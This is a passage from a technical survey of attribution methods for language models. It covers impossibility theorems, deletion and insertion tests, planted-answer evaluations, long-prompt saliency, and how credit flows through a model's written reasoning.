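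*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out what knowledge about a model is enough to make an explanation informative. The paper defines an explanation as informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that was still possible given the model's output at $x$. This requirement is weak, but SHAP doesn't meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth. It fails even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. SHAP remains uninformative when it explains any finite number of inputs. If the user knows that the tree has a limited depth, SHAP becomes informative.

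Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover them. In the example, the gradient is +1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, which correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. For a larger change, the gradient is useful only if it can't change too quickly. If the slope at the input is $s$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, it keeps its sign for a distance of at least $|s|/\beta$. With a slope of 1 and $\beta = 10$, the output must keep rising for at least 0.1. Without such a limit, the output could start falling after an arbitrarily short distance. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative when both the gradient and its rate of change are bounded.

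They restrict their proofs to tabular data and leave language models for future work. They also ask what a user can rule out with certainty, so an explanation that is uninformative in their sense could still support a good guess. Users who receive a token map for a language model's answer rarely receive a bound on $\beta$ with it.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous inputs for convenience, but a small example shows that their argument also works for tokens, which are discrete. Suppose one position in a prompt can hold a mask, "black" or "white", and the mask is the baseline. One model's target is 0, 1 and 2 for these three options, and another's is 0, 1 and −2. "Black" scores 1 in both models, so one cannot tell from this score whether switching to "white" would raise or lower the target.

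The score does give the exact effect of replacing "black" with the mask, because that is the comparison it makes. This no longer holds when tokens interact. The earlier AND and OR functions have identical Shapley values, but deleting one token changes the output only for AND. If a class of models contains both functions, no test based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to predict the effect of a deletion better than guessing.

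### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to some attribution methods for language models because they are not complete in practice. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model errors, uses AttnLRP and acknowledges that this method relaxes strict conservation. Integrated Gradients also loses completeness when a model switches experts along the integration path, as Nguyen found with OLMoE. But being incomplete does not make a method more informative. If the incompleteness comes from numerical error, the scores are those of a complete method with noise added.

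A better way out is to drop the axioms and optimise for the task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this for components inside a language model, such as attention heads and neurons. Their method works as follows:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a random number $k$, and use the scores to decide which $k$ components should mostly keep their normal activity. Move the others towards their activity on a contrasting prompt.
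3. Measure how well the model keeps its original behaviour, using a loss that the practitioner has chosen.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss, and repeat with a new $k$.

In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives a version of Integrated Gradients. Further training moves the scores towards the ranking that best preserves the behaviour. The method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

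Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, partly because it learns only an ordering. Learning only an ordering would not be enough to exempt it, because the theorem still covers orderings made from complete and linear scores. Their stronger argument is that the method directly optimises a task the practitioner has defined, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The benchmark result supports this, though the benchmark also measures how well the top-ranked components preserve the model's behaviour. A high score is good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about others.

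### When equally good models disagree

In the example of $f$ and $g$, models that behave differently get the same scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a theorem that starts from the opposite situation, where models perform equally well but get different scores.

Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Because either can stand in for much of the other, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another run on the same data may produce one that relies mainly on the debt ratio. They prove that when this can happen, no ranking of the features has all three of these properties:

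- *Faithful*: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to the output. Caraker and colleagues also summarise the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong because Integrated Gradients has both.

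Their theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model in the set gives more credit to the first and another gives more credit to the second. Under this assumption, a ranking of the features can't be complete, stable and faithful at once. Suppose the two features are income and the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model, including the one that gives more credit to the debt ratio, so it is unfaithful to that model.

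Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces such sets of models. If the data and the training procedure treat two features symmetrically, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two independent runs disagree half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. However, rankings can flip much less than half the time. In one experiment on artificial data, the rate was 16% to 19% for single models, perhaps because a finite sample is never perfectly symmetric. Averaging the attributions of 25 separately trained models reduced it to between 3% and 4%. Averaging sacrifices completeness, because truly interchangeable features end up tied.

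*Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks had the same data and task but different random seeds, and all performed well. The average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. This makes any single map a poor guide to which parts of a heartbeat matter medically. Each map could still be correct for its own network, because networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions.

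Someone who asks why a particular model wrote "Boston" is asking about one fixed set of weights. Stability across other models is then irrelevant, and without that requirement the contradiction in the 2026 theorem disappears. A ranking that follows the model's attributions is faithful, and it is complete unless two scores are equal. Caraker and colleagues accept this. They list a training process that yields only one model among the exceptions, and they distinguish explaining what a specific model learned from explaining what a class of models tends to learn. Averaging over 25 retrained models would explain only what the class tends to learn, and few people could afford to retrain a large language model 25 times.

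The theorem does matter when someone generalises from one model to others. Suppose a prompt describes a patient's visit to "Dr Lee, the surgeon", and a model infers that Lee works in a hospital. Because "Dr" and "surgeon" often occur together, one version of the model could rely mostly on the title and the next mostly on the job. A developer who tested the first version and concluded that the title mattered most would need to repeat the test after the update.

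## How are attributions tested, and how do they score when the right answer is known?

The impossibility theorems do not determine how well a method works on a given trained model, so researchers have to test it. A perturbation test removes or reveals tokens in order of their scores and measures how the output changes. A planted-answer test uses a task where the experimenter already knows which part of the input determines the answer, and checks whether that part gets the high scores.

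### Removing and revealing tokens

Suppose a method ranks the four tokens of a prompt in the order A, B, C, D, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. In a deletion test, we remove A, then B as well, and so on, measuring the probability of the same answer after each removal. An insertion test starts with no tokens and adds them back in the same order.

| Tokens removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
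|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve. With a good ranking, the answer's score falls early as we delete tokens and recovers early as we insert them, so the area should be low for deletion and high for insertion. In this example, a simple average gives 0.32 for deletion and 0.68 for insertion.

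The two tests can disagree. Suppose a method finds only the first copy of the payment deadline in the contract that states it twice. It scores well on insertion, because one copy is enough to restore the answer, but poorly on deletion, because the second copy keeps the answer in place.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency make one cut instead of drawing a curve:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top tokens})$$

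$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{top tokens only})$$

If we count only A as a top token, comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ and sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. With these definitions, a good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Papers on language models often call the deletion and insertion tests RISE, after a 2018 paper on explaining image classifiers that used them. Walker and Ewetz delete whole sentences, replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens from the highest score downwards. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, test models that read both images and text, and measure the probability of a complete response:

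$$f = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid \text{altered prompt}, y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without averaging, a 100-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 would have a total probability of about 0.00003, and longer responses would look worse simply because of their length.

Perturbation tests need no human labels, which Sarpong and Commey consider their main advantage. But they have to match what the scores are meant to explain. Nguyen's rule is that a test should alter only the tokens that were eligible for credit and measure the same target. If the target was a whole answer, the test should measure the probability of the original answer instead of letting the model write a new one.

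### Should the size of a score count?

RISE uses only the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that we could add the same constant to every score without changing the result, even though a token that had scored zero would now seem to matter. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring or MAS, adds a penalty when the output and the credit run out at different rates. For deletion, before a final rescaling, it is the average over all steps $k$ of

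$$M_k + |M_k - D_k|$$

$M_k$ is the output after $k$ removals, rescaled to run from 1 to 0. $D_k$ is the remaining tokens' share of the total credit. A lower score is better. The insertion version subtracts the penalty, and a higher score is better.

Walker and colleagues show the effect on a picture of a warplane. On plain insertion, a variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reversed the order, giving 0.809 and 0.908. They regard this as a correction because the Guided Backpropagation map was sharper and had less noise. But Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so the sharpness of the warplane map is weak evidence that it describes the network.

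MAS also assumes that credit and output should fall in proportion, which is reasonable only if the tokens' effects are additive. With the AND function, removing either token reduces the output to 0. A map that splits the credit equally still has half of it left at that point, so its penalty is ½, while a map that gives one token all the credit has no penalty. MAS therefore gives a better score to a map that leaves out one of two equally necessary premises.

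Small choices in the procedure matter too. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which proposes a signed attribution method for reasoning models, uses the signed scores for RISE but sets negative ones to zero for MAS, so its RISE and MAS results describe slightly different attribution maps.

### How perturbation tests mislead

When the output falls after a token is deleted, the token may have mattered, or the damaged text may have disrupted the model. Comparing a ranking with random token orders partly controls for this, because random orders damage the text too. Nguyen compared each Integrated Gradients ranking on OLMoE with five random orders over 12 positions, a test that an uninformative ranking should win about half the time. The Integrated Gradients rankings won on 91% of answer tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, even though the scores failed completeness.

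The percentages measure how often the rankings won, but not by how much. Some of the wins may also have come from tokens unrelated to the question. The start token, an attention sink, was eligible for credit, and a ranking that puts it near the top would do well under deletion for almost any prompt. Comparing with random orders doesn't correct for this, because the start token usually comes later in a random order.

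Walker and colleagues cite earlier work which found that changing the replacement for removed input, for example from a blurred image to random pixels, can also change which attribution method scores best. The same problem arises on text with padding, masks and zero vectors.

### A metric that rewarded keeping more words

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler kind of perturbation in 2024. Instead of removing the top tokens outright, their soft metrics treat each score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$. A token that isn't kept has its embedding set to zero. The metrics then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

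$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

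Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that the scores also determine how many words survive. The expected number is simply the sum of the scores. A method that gives three words 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 keeps 0.9 words on average, while one that gives them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 keeps 2.1. Both rank the words identically, but the second leaves the model with much more text to work from. Here are their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews:

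| Method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method in the table, almost certainly because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, benefited from the same bias.

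Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If two tokens score 0.81 and 0.09, their average is 0.45. Taking square roots ($\alpha = ½$) gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to a target of 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the words. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

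With the correction, random scores fell to last place on average sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and Mistral. No method clearly won. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, but the next best score on the second model was 0.517. On the first, its lead came from one dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. (Values can exceed 1 when removing some tokens changes the output more than zeroing all of them.) Attention weights and Value Zeroing both had higher averages than Grad-ELLM across the other four datasets.

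Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Their correction equalises how much text is kept, but text with zeroed embeddings is still unlike anything in the training data.

### Planting the answer

A planted-answer test avoids some of this because it compares the scores with a known answer without damaging the input. It is hard, though, to make sure that the model uses the part that the experimenter planted.

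Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens in the training data of text classifiers. They tested two models on texts in which only the planted tokens could give away the label. The model trained on the altered data was almost 100% accurate, while a model trained on the original data was right half the time, which is chance.

Even with such a clean test, the best method depended on the model. Gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.87 on BERT in all nine tests, but around 0.5 on the LSTM in six of them. Gradient times input found a single planted token every time on the LSTM. Its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the label depended on two tokens together, a drop that a test with a single planted token would have missed.

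Training data is harder to alter for large language models, so researchers usually alter the prompt instead, in a way that tells them which parts should get credit. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school maths problems and assumed that only the original sentences should get credit. Their coverage score is the fraction of original sentences whose share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5% of the credit.

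They also ran deletion tests on the same kind of problem, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B when each method assigns credit for the final sentence directly to the prompt:

| Method | Coverage (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.382 | 0.310 |
| Context length probing | 0.368 | 0.224 |
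| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.353 | 0.315 |
| ReAGent | 0.196 | 0.248 |
| Sentence erasure | 0.191 | 0.238 |

Integrated Gradients has the best coverage but nearly the worst deletion score. Sentence erasure has the worst coverage and the second-best deletion score. One likely reason is that sentence erasure and context length probing both replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, exactly as the deletion test does. The coverage score is also biased, because it is higher when sentences get roughly equal credit. A faithful map therefore scores lower if one sentence of a problem matters much more than the others. Coverage varies widely between problems, with standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.30, so the small differences between the top three methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

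*DeltaTrace* measures evidence recall on questions where annotators or the task itself identify the relevant passages. It takes the top-ranked tokens, 10% of the input in most tasks, and reports what share of the relevant tokens are among them. If a 1,000-token prompt has 20 relevant tokens and 15 of them are in the top 100, recall is 75%. Recall depends only on ranking, so the relevant tokens don't need to receive equal credit. For annotated questions, though, the labels identify the facts a person would need, and the model may have known some of them already.

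### One decisive example among ten

Ye and colleagues designed a test that requires some reasoning. Their prompts give a model ten examples, followed by a question. Nine of the examples fit two rules, and one fits only the right rule. In one task, "a a" becomes "a a a a" and "n n" becomes "n n n n", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. The deciding example is "t t t", which becomes "t t t t t", and this fits only the rule of adding two. For the question "x", the right answer is therefore "x x x", and the rival answer, from doubling, is "x x".

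There were five tasks like this and a sixth that only required looking up which digit went with a letter. Each task had 360 questions. In the five ambiguous tasks, each rule was correct for half the questions, and the decisive example could be anywhere except first, because if it came first, the second example would be the one that revealed the conflict. Ye and colleagues used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned the models to solve each task and discarded any wrong answers. Their overall conclusions were the same without fine-tuning.

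An example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores, except with erasure, which removed the whole example at once. The strict measure was how often the decisive example scored highest (10% by chance), and the lenient measure was how often it scored in the top two (20% by chance). The lenient measure makes sense because the decisive example reveals the rule only when the model compares it with another example.

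Erasure did best overall, unsurprisingly, because the tasks were built so that removing the decisive example makes the rule ambiguous. Among the gradient methods, simple gradient norm was usually the most accurate and Integrated Gradients the least, on all six tasks. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest that the length of an embedding mostly reflects properties such as word frequency, which don't help distinguish these examples.

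The comparison was slightly unfair to Integrated Gradients. The target for erasure, gradient norm and gradient times input was contrastive, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the rival answer. The target for Integrated Gradients was only the probability of the right answer. A contrastive version might have narrowed the gap. Integrated Gradients also used a zero baseline, though a padding baseline did worse on the one model where it was tried.

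Three of the tasks were hard for every method, and some methods often failed even on the simple lookup task. Attention weights generally performed poorly. A much cruder method, which picked the example whose spelling was closest to the question and answer, was fairly competitive, although gradient norm often beat it.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models directly which example had been most informative. This worked better on larger models, especially for lookup and one of the letter tasks, while the gradient methods tended to get worse as models grew. But when the prompt had 50 or 100 examples instead of 10, the gradient methods on Gemma-2-2B held steady or improved, even though the chance that two random picks would include the right example fell to 4% and then 2%. Asking the model became steadily less accurate as the number of examples increased.

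These trends come from models with at most 27 billion parameters that were not trained to follow instructions. Today's models are much larger and have had a lot of further training, so asking them could work considerably better or fail in other ways. The decline in gradient methods also covers only 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is a short range to extrapolate from.

### Why erasure missed the decisive example

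Erasure often failed to find the decisive example, even though removing it should always hurt the answer if the question can't be answered without it. To see why, Ye and colleagues removed that example and had Gemma-2-2B answer without it.

| Rival rules | Right without it, first rule correct | Right without it, second rule correct | Erasure: top two | Erasure: top one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
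| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Verb is "like", or object is a city | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or text starts with "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |

In three tasks, the model had a strong default rule. For instance, when the examples were ambiguous, it nearly always picked the letter in a fixed position, so it was right 98% of the time when that was the correct rule.

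Half the questions follow the default rule, so removing the decisive example changes almost nothing and erasure can find it only by chance. In the other half, removing the example flips the answer, so erasure finds it. The expected success rate is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 55\%$ for ranking the decisive example first and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ for ranking it in the top two. Erasure's scores on the three tasks with strong defaults were close to these figures, mostly slightly below them.

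In the adding task, the model had only a mild preference. Without the decisive example, its prediction was presumably uncertain, so the probability of the right answer fell even when the answer stayed the same, and erasure could detect that. The preference was about as mild in the title-case task, but erasure did no better there than in the tasks with strong defaults, so a default rule can't be the whole explanation.

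It's also debatable whether erasure made a mistake. If Gemma would have given the same answer without the decisive example, its answer did not depend on that example, and a score near zero is faithful in the leave-one-out sense. A careful reader would need the decisive example to work out the rule, but the model could do without it half the time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these tasks differently from how they intended. Bastings and colleagues had ruled this problem out by showing that a model without the planted rule was at chance under every label. Here, a method that found the decisive example 100% of the time might be describing the puzzle more accurately than it describes the model.

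The model's preference for one rule also comes from its training, and no token in the prompt can receive credit for that. When an answer comes mostly from a default, an attribution method still has to divide a score among the prompt's tokens, and the resulting map doesn't show that the prompt wasn't the main cause.

### Finding a needle in a long prompt

The prompts in these tests are short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested long ones in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in up to 10,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked the model for the password. After checking that it answered correctly, they measured the share of the credit for "Yin" that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. In principle, the unrelated text should get none.

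The results for Mistral-7B were as follows:

| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to each token) | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 (linear model of attention weights) | 20.4% | 5.6% |
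| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% |

On the two models tested at 10,000 tokens, the existing methods assigned 94% to 99% of the credit to irrelevant text. In an example map from AT2, much of that credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of these adjustments small. The penalty helps on this test because the relevant share rises whenever a method suppresses small scores across the unrelated text. The adjustments measure how much more likely the answer would become if a token got more attention, which isn't quite the same as how much the model relied on that token.

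The relevant tokens' share of the credit falls steeply as the prompt gets longer, because thousands of tiny scores on unrelated tokens add up. Compared with an equal split across all tokens, however, every method in the table improves with length. In the 10,000-token prompt, only about 72 tokens are relevant, and AT2 gives them 5.6% of the credit, nearly eight times their equal share. At 1,000 tokens, it gives the relevant tokens less than three times their equal share.

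The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer, and Zhang and colleagues do not check this by removing it. Thousands of extra tokens might well make the model less certain of the password. The test can also be too lenient, because it counts credit on the start of the system prompt as correct even if that credit only reflects an attention sink.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that the rankings can still be useful, even those from gradient norm, which put almost 99% of its credit in the wrong place in the needle test. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions about them. With half the tokens gone, accuracy was 79.6% using gradient norm and 81.2% using AT2, compared with 45.5% when they removed tokens without regard to importance. With 90% gone, the figures were 41.0%, 56.0%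 and 3.6%, respectively.

Scores like these can be of some help in shortening a prompt or finding a few passages worth reading. They are much less reliable when someone adds them up across a long document and reports that one section received 40% of the credit, since most of that total may come from commas.

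## Where does the credit go when a model reasons before it answers?

Most of the credit goes to the reasoning. Suppose a prompt contains this problem: "Pens come in boxes of 12. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left?" The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is" and then "31". If we attribute the final "31", the step "36 − 5 = 31" gets most of the credit, because the model only has to copy its result. The 12, the 3 and the 5 in the prompt get very little.

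### Why the last step gets the credit

Attribution methods keep the model's written reasoning fixed while they score the prompt. If we delete "12" from the problem, the model can still read "36 − 5 = 31" in its reasoning and answer 31, so leave-one-out gives "12" a score near zero. But if the boxes had held 10 instead of 12, the model would have written different reasoning and answered 25.

We can see what is missing by treating the numbers as continuous variables. Let $x$ be the number of pens per box, $r = 3x - 5$ the result of the reasoning, and $y = r$ the answer that the model copies from it. Then

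$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial y}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{dr}{dx} = 0 + 1 \times 3 = 3$$

Adding one pen per box raises the answer by 3, entirely through the reasoning. An ordinary attribution gives $x$ only the direct term, which is 0, and gives the credit to $r$. Gradient methods can't compute the term for the effect through $r$, because the model picks each reasoning token from its vocabulary, and a discrete choice has no gradient. A gradient can still reach the prompt through the attention layers, but only with the reasoning tokens held fixed.

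*State over Tokens* (2025) helps explain why the answer depends so much on this text. The text carries the process forward from one token's run to the next. (Software usually caches some vectors from earlier runs, but it could recompute them from the text.) Writing down the 36 helps the model use it several tokens later. The paper also warns that the tokens may not do what their English meaning suggests.

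The credit that attribution gives to reasoning tokens reflects a real effect on the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, using maths word problems and Qwen3-4B-Base. They used attention weights to estimate how much information passed through each token to the answer, then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model generate again. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed the answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, so even accurate credit can be hard to interpret.

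The mistake is to conclude that the prompt hardly mattered, which is the self-attribution fallacy.

### How much credit the reasoning absorbs

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this absorption with AttnLRP on Qwen-3 8B. The model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, such as X1 = V and X2 = X1, scattered through unrelated text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%.

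They also checked whether attribution still found the assignments that determined the answer. They ranked the prompt tokens by score and measured the share of the decisive tokens that appeared in the top 10%. This recovery rate was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average.

The ranking left out the model's own text, so the reasoning's large share alone could not lower the recovery rate. The prompt scores must also have been in a worse order. This could happen if the answer still depends directly on the question's wording, such as a formatting instruction, but takes its facts from the reasoning.

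The main text describes the method as AttnLRP, but an appendix lists perturbation, a form of leave-one-out, as the method behind the recovery figures. All the figures above come from a single example, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other prompts. The general pattern is more credible, because Nguyen found 29% of the credit on the generated prefix even in answers of at most 16 tokens.

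### Tracing the credit back to the prompt

Pan and colleagues propose a method called FlashTrace, which attributes the reasoning as well as the answer:

1. Attribute the answer to the prompt and the reasoning.
2. Use the scores on the reasoning tokens as weights, and attribute the weighted reasoning to the prompt and the reasoning.
3. Multiply the prompt's new scores by the share of credit that the reasoning received in step 1, and add them to the prompt's original scores.

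The method can repeat the last two steps. If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of prompt token $i$ in pass $k$, counting from 0, and $c_k$ is the reasoning's share of the credit in that pass, the final score has one term for each pass:

$$s_i = s_{i,0} + c_0\, s_{i,1} + c_0 c_1\, s_{i,2} + \dots$$

Take a prompt with two parts, A and B, and one extra pass:

| | A | B | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, explaining the answer | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
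| Second pass, explaining the reasoning | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second pass × 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

A's total is $0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15$ and B's is $0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49$, with 0.36 still on the reasoning. B now ranks above A. Dropping the reasoning's score and rescaling the rest would have given A 60% and B 40%, leaving A ahead. Pan and colleagues dropped and rescaled scores this way for the older methods in their comparisons.

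If every later pass divided the credit like the second one, the totals would approach 0.21 for A, 0.79 for B and zero for the reasoning. Pan and colleagues used only one extra pass in most of their experiments.

Multiplying the scores assumes that whatever led the model to write a reasoning step deserves credit for that step's effect on the answer. This is often reasonable, but not always. If the prompt includes "Show your working", that instruction may be the main reason the model wrote "3 × 12 = 36" at all. The instruction could then get a large share of the credit for "31", though it has little to do with why the answer was 31 rather than 30.

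### Making long outputs affordable

Most attribution methods explain one token at a time, so explaining 5,000 reasoning tokens takes 5,000 attributions. Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours for a single output of this length.

FlashTrace avoids the repetition by explaining the sum of the target tokens' vectors. At each attention head, source token $j$ contributes $\lambda_{ij} v_j$ to target position $i$, where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output transformation. Since $v_j$ is the same for every target, it can be taken outside the sum:

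$$\sum_{i} \lambda_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i} \lambda_{ij}$$

If token $j$ receives attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 from three target positions, its total contribution is $0.6\,v_j$. The program adds the three weights first, so it processes the long vector $v_j$ only once. In the second pass, it multiplies each attention weight by the target token's score from the first pass before adding them.

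The method then scores the contribution $z$ by how much closer it brings us to the target vector $y$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y = (4, 2)$ and $z = (3, 1)$, the score is $6 - 2 = 4$. If $z = (-1, 0)$, the difference is $6 - 7 = -1$, and the score is 0. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token worked against the output.

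For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest of the older methods took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues ran this comparison with a prompt of only 100 tokens, on five graphics cards with a total of 400 GB of memory. FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on a long target. On multi-hop questions with a context of 2,048 tokens, AttnLRP was faster, taking 1.19 seconds to FlashTrace's 3.58, but it did much worse in the deletion test.

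The sum also loses information. If a prompt token contributes $(2, 0)$ at one position and $(-2, 0)$ at another, the contributions cancel and the token scores 0, even though it affected both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say they didn't see it harm the results. They compared FlashTrace with a slower version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the slower version scored 0.116 on the RISE deletion test, where lower is better, and FlashTrace scored 0.128. The slower version took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72, so for reasoning this short, many users could wait for the more accurate version.

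### A graph over sentences

Walker and Ewetz keep the reasoning steps separate but reduce the cost by working with sentences. Their method, CAGE, can use any of the usual attribution methods as its base:

1. For each generated sentence, score all the earlier sentences, both in the prompt and in the model's own text.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the scores behind each generated sentence add up to 1. These are the weights of the graph's connections.
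3. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and add up the paths.

Suppose the prompt contains sentences A and B, and the model writes two steps before its answer:

| Generated sentence | Weights of earlier sentences |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | A 0.2, B 0.8 |
| Step 2 | A 0.5, step 1 0.5 |
| Answer | B 0.1, step 1 0.1, step 2 0.8 |

A connects to the answer only indirectly, through three paths. The path through step 2 contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, the path through step 1 contributes $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and the path through both contributes $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. A and B each total 0.50. All the credit goes to the prompt, because every path traced back from the answer must end there.

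With $n$ steps between a prompt sentence and the answer, there can be $2^n$ paths, since a path may include or skip each step. Ten steps already allow 1,024. If the matrix $W$ holds the weights, its square covers all paths with two connections, its cube covers those with three, and so on. A single formula adds them all up:

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

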